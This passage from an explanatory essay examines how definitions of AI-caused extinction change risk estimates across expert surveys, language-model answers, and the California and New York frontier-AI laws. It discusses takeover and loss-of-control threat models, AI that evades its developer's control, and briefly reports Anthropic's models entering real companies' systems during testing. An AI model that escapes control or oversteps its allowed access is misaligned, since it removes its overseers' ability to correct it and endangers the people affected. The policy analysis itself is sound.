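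Two patterns fit this explanation less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. Longer reasoning barely changed models' best guesses but raised the upper limits of their ranges. Kauk suggests that newer systems might be starting to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, but says the data don't show this. Newer models also agreed more closely with each other, which could equally come from training on the same published estimates.

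### How people divide the same risk

Researchers who could divide their probability among several causes gave people a much larger role. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes the August 2020 survey that used the avoidability test. The survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and gave probabilities for five scenarios and an option for anything else. In three of the scenarios, powerful, misaligned AI systems took control of the future. The other two were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

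*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a median between 10% and 12.5% for each of its five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means for the five were between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together averaged between 30% and 36%, whereas almost none of the language models' answers named malicious use. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50%, so counting every catastrophe in the survey would double that person's estimate compared with counting only takeovers. This is close to the factor of 1.8 in Christiano's breakdown.

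The researchers' answers differ from the language models' partly because of the question format. Clarke and colleagues split takeover into three scenarios, while Hendrycks's list has a single category for rogue AI. If the 75 researchers had been limited to one cause from a short list, most might well have named takeover too, and the third of the risk they assigned to war and misuse would have disappeared from the results.

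The doubling is also only a typical value. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. A person who puts 70% on misuse would have to multiply their takeover estimate by more than three to cover every scenario. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The organisers acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly distinct, and advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

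All 75 researchers worked on the safety or governance of AI, and other experts might divide the risk differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, of whom only about ten were safety researchers. Respondents formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other viewing it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers rejected the second claim much more strongly than academics or people in industry did.

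Field didn't ask for probabilities by cause, but the two views imply different ones. If AI has no goals and an off switch that always works, most of the ways it could cause extinction start with people misusing it or depending on it too much. A definition that excludes misuse would then remove most of the risk. It would remove much less for someone who expects AI to resist control. In written comments, one respondent said the most pressing current risk came from "evil corporations", not evil AI. Another thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow harm to society, such as inequality and fake news. People with either opinion would probably find the question about "human inability to control" AI too narrow.

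The sample was small. Only about 10% of those Field invited by email responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence that both views exist among experts than of how common each is.

### A condition that looks like a change of definition

Some differences between surveys come from something other than attribution. In March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They used the Expert Survey's question about "future AI advances", but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people whose answers they could match before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the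 60–80% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023.

The added assumption is a condition rather than an attribution rule, and such conditions can have a very large effect. When asked in 2023 to suppose that nobody made any effort to avoid an AI takeover, Christiano raised his estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build from 15% to 50%, though he warned that "no effort" is hard to define. The condition more than tripled his estimate, a much larger effect than the attribution rule had in his breakdown.

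The Harvard result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the condition. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares also replaced free answers with seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so people who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 4%. One of the two researchers gave the talk, and they acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after hearing him.

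### What a direct test would require

None of these studies isolates the attribution rule. That would require randomly assigning similar people to different rules while keeping the outcome, deadline and conditions the same. The Expert Survey came closest, since two of its versions differed only in the cause they named, but neither defined "causing". A respondent to the question about AI advances could have included every war fought with AI, only wars that would not have been fatal without it, or no wars at all. The results show what happens when a question mentions loss of control, but not how much people's estimates would change if they carefully applied a but-for test instead of a principal-cause test.

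A better experiment would give one group a definition that covers only loss of control and another a definition that also covers misuse and war, with examples of what to include. Each person would then divide their total estimate among the causes, as Christiano did. Researchers could use these breakdowns to work out how much each person's estimate should change with the definition, and compare that with the actual difference between the groups. Any discrepancy would come from wording or chance.

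Such an experiment would need many participants because people disagree so much about the level of risk. The answers to the Expert Survey had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between the means at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Christiano's breakdown, which might raise a mean from 9% to 16%, would take fewer than 200 people per group. The Expert Survey is therefore large enough to include this test in a future round, but surveys as small as Field's or the one at Harvard could easily miss even the larger effect.

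## Which definition fits which decision

An estimate of extinction from AI can guide a decision only if it counts the extinctions that the decision could prevent. Let each p be the probability of one way humanity could die out, and each f the fraction of that probability that a decision would remove. The decision then lowers the risk of extinction by

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ.

If the decision makes a scenario more likely, that scenario's f is negative. An attribution rule is a crude version of this sum, because it gives every scenario either a 1 or a 0. If the 1s go to exactly the scenarios where the decision would help, the estimate is the largest reduction in risk that the decision could achieve. Otherwise, the estimate includes risk that the decision can't reduce, or omits risk that it can.

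### Funding alignment research

A foundation deciding whether to fund alignment research mainly needs an estimate of loss of control. In the invented set of 10,000 futures, 200 end in extinction because AI acts against everyone's wishes. If a $100 million research programme would prevent 10% of those extinctions, it would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, at a cost of $50 million per 0.1 points. If the foundation instead applied the 10% to the but-for estimate of 4.1%, it would expect a reduction of 0.41 points, at about $24 million per 0.1 points. That cost is too low because the but-for estimate includes attacks and wars that this research would do little to prevent.

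A rule can also be too narrow for this purpose. Manifold's rogue-AI market excludes harm from risks that operators knew about and ignored, but those may be the risks that alignment researchers are trying to reduce.

What the foundation should count also depends on what the research covers. Work on making each system obey its owner would not prevent the 70 futures in which an AI-run economy displaces people, but work on how large numbers of systems behave together might. If the programme also trains models to refuse dangerous requests, the foundation should count some cases of misuse as well.

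### Limiting access to dangerous capabilities

A government might require licences for powerful models, ban the release of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model works), or make developers remove hazardous knowledge. For these decisions, the relevant extinctions are those that people cause with AI and could not have caused without it. They occur in 80 of the imagined futures, or 0.8%. An estimate that counts only loss of control would leave them all out, so it could make the limits look worthless. The XPT's one-year window would cut the 0.8% to 0.5%, although the limits would prevent an attack just as well if the attackers waited three years before carrying it out.

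A comparison with a world without AI is also too broad if a similar model is already available. Restricting a new model achieves little when attackers can download another that is just as useful, so the government should compare the risk with and without access to the new model. Policymakers call the difference marginal risk.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that limits on access to AI models can last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. In their view, restrictions therefore delay wider access by only a few months, and governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

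A short delay removes more of the risk if the risk is concentrated in a short period. If the 0.8% is spread evenly over 50 years, a six-month delay removes about a hundredth of it, or 0.008 percentage points. If all of it falls in the two years before governments have better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the same delay removes a quarter of it, or 0.2 percentage points. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and this calculation suggests that they help most when governments use the time to build other defences.

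### Slowing or halting AI development

The relevant figure for deciding whether to develop AI at all is the extinction risk it adds minus the risk it removes. In the imagined futures, 410 of the 500 extinctions would not have happened without AI, and the other 90 would have happened anyway. Suppose AI also prevents extinction in 60 of the futures where humanity survives, for instance by finding a treatment for a pandemic. Without AI, there would then be 150 extinctions instead of 500, and the risk would be 1.5% instead of 5.0%. Never developing AI would therefore reduce the risk by 3.5 percentage points, which is less than the but-for estimate of 4.1% and more than the 2.0% for loss of control.

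The avoidability test in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers would be especially misleading for deciding whether to halt AI. It can attribute a nuclear war to AI because a better-developed AI would have prevented the war. Halting AI would not prevent that war, but including the war in the estimate would make a halt look more attractive.

A real halt would also lower the probability by less than 3.5 points, because today's systems would remain in use. A temporary pause would postpone many of the extinctions instead of preventing them, unless people used the time to make later systems safer.

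AI also removes some risks, which is easy to forget, and restrictions could sacrifice some of that benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that limits on AI can take useful tools away from defenders, while determined attackers train their own. Google, for example, has used language models to improve its search for flaws in open-source software. That is evidence that AI prevents ordinary cyberattacks, not extinction, so the 60 prevented extinctions remain a guess that anyone arguing for or against a halt has to make.

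### Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war

To rank AI against other dangers, a government needs categories that don't overlap. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that the probabilities of events can be added up only if the events are separate and someone can describe them.

Giving either AI or pandemics priority would avoid double counting, but it would hide the overlap. Separate rows for the shared cases keep that information. Under the earlier assumptions about which of the imagined futures involve a pandemic or a war, the rows are:

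| Category | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI, without a pandemic or war | 2.7% |
| Pandemics that needed AI | 0.8% |
| Other pandemics | 0.2% |
| Wars that only AI made fatal to everyone | 0.6% |
| Other wars | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 0.4% |

These add up to the correct total of 5.0%. A health agency can add the two pandemic rows to get 1.0%, the extinction risk that vaccines and early warning might address. An AI regulator can add the three rows that depend on AI to get 4.1%. Both sums are valid, but a ranking that included both would count the AI-dependent pandemics twice.

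Sorting scenarios this way requires a lot of detail about each one. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government gave them the time, street corner and wind direction of an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and asked for their likely losses. The AI stories would include what would have happened otherwise and what could have reduced the damage, which is the information a but-for test requires.

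### The case for a narrow rule

The main argument for counting only loss of control is that misuse requires different remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the primary defences against misuse belong outside the model, because the model often lacks the context needed to tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudster can ask a model for a persuasive email without revealing whether it is for marketing or theft. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud without changing the model. For biological weapons, the defences are controls on materials and checks on orders.

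They conclude that terrorists' use of language models "does not make bioterror an AI risk", any more than the information available online makes it an internet risk. They think calling it an AI risk would encourage governments to neglect defences that work against every attacker.

This argument is stronger about remedies than about causes. AI was not a but-for cause of a sect's attack if the sect could have found the same instructions online, but it was if the sect could not have succeeded without the model, even if checking the sect's DNA order would have been the cheapest way to stop the attack.

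Not everyone accepts that the best defences are outside the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the view that some outputs are harmful in themselves, so developers can prevent them most efficiently while building the model. The paper nevertheless finds many criticisms of this approach compelling.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that outside defences would work against weak AI but fail against a much more capable adversary. The group, which published the scenario *AI 2027* and expects very rapid progress, compares the problem to espionage. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state must also make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy. Similarly, people facing a superintelligent AI would need it not to want to harm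 them.

That reply is mainly about loss of control, but it also affects misuse. If an AI system could defeat every outside defence, the best chance of preventing a terrorist attack with it would be to keep terrorists from getting it or to make it refuse to help them. The more capable AI becomes, the less safe it is to assume that ordinary biosecurity will deal with misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also weaken the claim that the remedies differ, because they think secure infrastructure and other outside defences would protect people from misaligned AI too. They expect organisations to test a system in less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions, and to reject one that pursues its instructions recklessly. The incidents disclosed by Anthropic in 2026 show a limit to this safeguard, since Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems during testing.

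Their essay contains another reason to keep the numbers separate. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. If research showed that loss of control could not happen, the estimate for it would fall to zero, while the estimate for misuse might stay the same. Readers who had seen only the total would not know how much to subtract.

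The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction because forecasters also have to use judgement for supposedly non-speculative risks. On Metaculus, for example, the middle half of forecasts of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The group also compares dismissing speculative risks to thinking in early March 2020 that COVID-19 was unlikely to become a disaster. This is a persuasive argument against ignoring loss of control, but not a reason to combine it with misuse.

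A number based on a broad definition is also easy to misread. Many people who hear of a 4.1% chance of extinction from AI will think of machines turning on humanity. But AI acts against everyone's wishes in fewer than half of the extinctions in the imagined futures. Shendruk's explanation of p(doom), which describes AI escaping human control, shows that journalists can make this assumption too. Readers who make it may think that better off-switches would address the whole danger.

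Companies have their own reasons to prefer a narrow rule. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a 2025 letter against New York's AI bill, compares blaming developers for unpredictable or theoretical harms to blaming a carmaker for every road accident. However, the history of cars only partly supports that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people did not at first consider manufacturers responsible for car safety, and that standards and expectations developed over the following century.

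### The case for a broad rule

Deaths from an attack that only AI made possible matter as much as deaths that AI causes on its own initiative. An estimate that leaves out such attacks can make AI look safe when it isn't.

A good reason to count extinction caused by AI itself together with extinction caused by people using AI is that the same developers could prevent both. The equal death toll isn't reason enough, since an asteroid could kill as many people. A company can delay a model, protect its weights from thieves, monitor its use or decide not to build it. When it considers releasing a model, it should count every death that the release would add, whether a terrorist uses the model or the model acts on its own.

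Developers can also help with defences outside their models. The safeguards that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists for developers include sharing information and tools that help governments and other organisations defend themselves. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where most defences belong, developers can still act against misuse.

The argument for the broad rule is stronger for decisions about building or releasing AI. A claim about what AI systems will do on their own needs the narrow rule. People read public estimates for both purposes, so a public estimate should give the total probability and the share that comes from loss of control, and should describe the total as the probability of an extinction that would not have happened without AI.

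### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Lawmakers have also had to choose an attribution rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". Its findings mention dangers from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". The full definition is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws.

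A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to serious harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

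- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are far below extinction. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million people alive. A company could find a substantial catastrophic risk under the act and still think extinction extremely unlikely, so its assessment would not be an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

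The attribution rule can still apply to extinction. The act doesn't define "materially contribute", but the phrase seems looser than the but-for test. In the two-virus case, for example, the AI would presumably have contributed materially, although it fails the but-for test. The act also sets no one-year limit, so the pathogen that a group stored for three years could fall within the first category, though the XPT's rule excludes it.

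The definition does not require anyone to decide whether a human or an AI intended to kill, as Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree does. Weapons assistance covers misuse, and evasion of control covers an AI that escapes without intending to hurt anyone. Intent may still matter for autonomous conduct, because crimes such as murder and theft normally depend on a person's state of mind, and the act doesn't explain how to judge the equivalent in an AI.

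The definition would probably exclude some misuse, such as a cyberattack by a person who closely supervises the model, even if the attack killed thousands of people. Such an attack doesn't involve one of the listed weapons, and the model neither acts without oversight nor evades its user's control. The single-incident requirement would also make it difficult to include a gradual loss of human power to an AI-run economy.

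Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI behind chatbots. This is a limited version of the but-for test. Without the restriction on sources, developers could excuse their models' dangerous answers on the ground that a competitor's model gives them too. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, presumably including lawful military use of AI. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

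This rule would give an estimate of roughly 2.8% to 3.6% for the imagined futures, assuming that frontier models and the listed weapons are involved. It would count the 200 cases of loss of control and the 80 attacks that needed AI, and exclude the 70 cases of economic displacement. The estimate is a range because the rule might also count two other groups. AI may have contributed materially to the 20 attacks that would have succeeded without it, and whether the 60 wars that automated weapons made fatal would count depends on human oversight and on who was fighting.

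The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold. For example, a loss of control counts if it injures one person. Each report must explain why the incident qualifies, and from 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries. If the office separates the incidents by type, forecasters will have some official data on how often misuse and loss of control cause harm, although incidents on this scale are weak evidence about extinction.

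### New York and the intervening human actor

The drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, treat harm by a person who uses AI in three different ways. The early versions called this person an "intervening human actor".

The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), would have attributed such harm to the developer's activities only if they made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to cause it. This tests for added risk, so an attack could count even if it might have succeeded without AI.

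The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that legislators passed that June set three stricter conditions. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. Both versions set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured.

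If "probable" means more likely than not, the second condition would exclude nearly every rare catastrophe. The experts forecast only a 1.5% chance per year of a large human-caused epidemic, even if AI could match top virologists. A court might interpret the word more loosely, but in a forecasting rule it could remove almost all misuse from the estimate. The third condition would be more useful to forecasters, because it limits the developer's responsibility to harms it could have done something about.

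The final law differs from both versions. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the threshold of more than 50 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill also dropped the special test for an intervening human actor, so a terrorist's deliberate use of a model can fall within the definition without being a "probable consequence" of its release.

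One related provision survives from the June version. Under it, nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. A developer can therefore still argue that a criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation, but the provision doesn't settle whether a court should accept that argument.

The broader attribution rule also has lighter consequences. The June version prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act drops this prohibition and penalizes failures such as not publishing a safety framework, not following it or not reporting an incident. Including misuse in a company's safety plan is much less contentious than holding the company liable for every attack, so developers and legislators can agree on a broad definition for disclosure while disagreeing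 about who should pay for the harm.

### A question that separates the causes

A forecasting question could provide the main numbers for these decisions by asking for a total and its parts:

> What is the probability that all humans die before January 1, 2100, in an extinction that would not have happened without AI? Include cases where AI's contribution ended long before the deaths. Then divide your answer among the following categories, using the first that fits each case. **(1) Loss of control:** AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who could not stop them. **(2) Misuse that fails without AI:** people set out to kill all or most of humanity, used AI to do it, and could not have succeeded without it. **(3) Remainder:** any other extinction in the total, including wars that would not have killed everyone without AI, harm that nobody intended, and causes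 nobody has thought of.

Someone who believed in the imagined futures would put the total probability of extinction from AI at 4.1%, with 2.0% for loss of control, 0.8% for misuse and 1.3% for the remainder. The foundation could use the 2.0%, and the government considering access limits could use the 0.8%. To compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, forecasters would also have to say how much of each part involves a pathogen or a war.

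Deciding whether to halt AI development also requires estimates of the probability of extinction from any cause if development continues and if it stops. In the example where AI could be removed entirely, these are 5.0% and 1.5%.

The order of the categories determines how to classify a case in which a terrorist steals a model and then loses control of it. In the question's order, that case counts as loss of control, but someone interested mainly in security might prefer to count it as misuse. Either order works if everyone uses the same one and the published results include it.

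The answer form should show forecasters the total and all three parts together, and require the parts to add up to the total. Otherwise a part could get higher estimates than the total, as loss of control did in the Expert Survey. The form should also accept very small numbers, such as one in a million, so that skeptics don't have to choose between 0% and 1%.

The published results should include each person's full answers, or at least the means, because the medians for the three parts might not add up to the median total.
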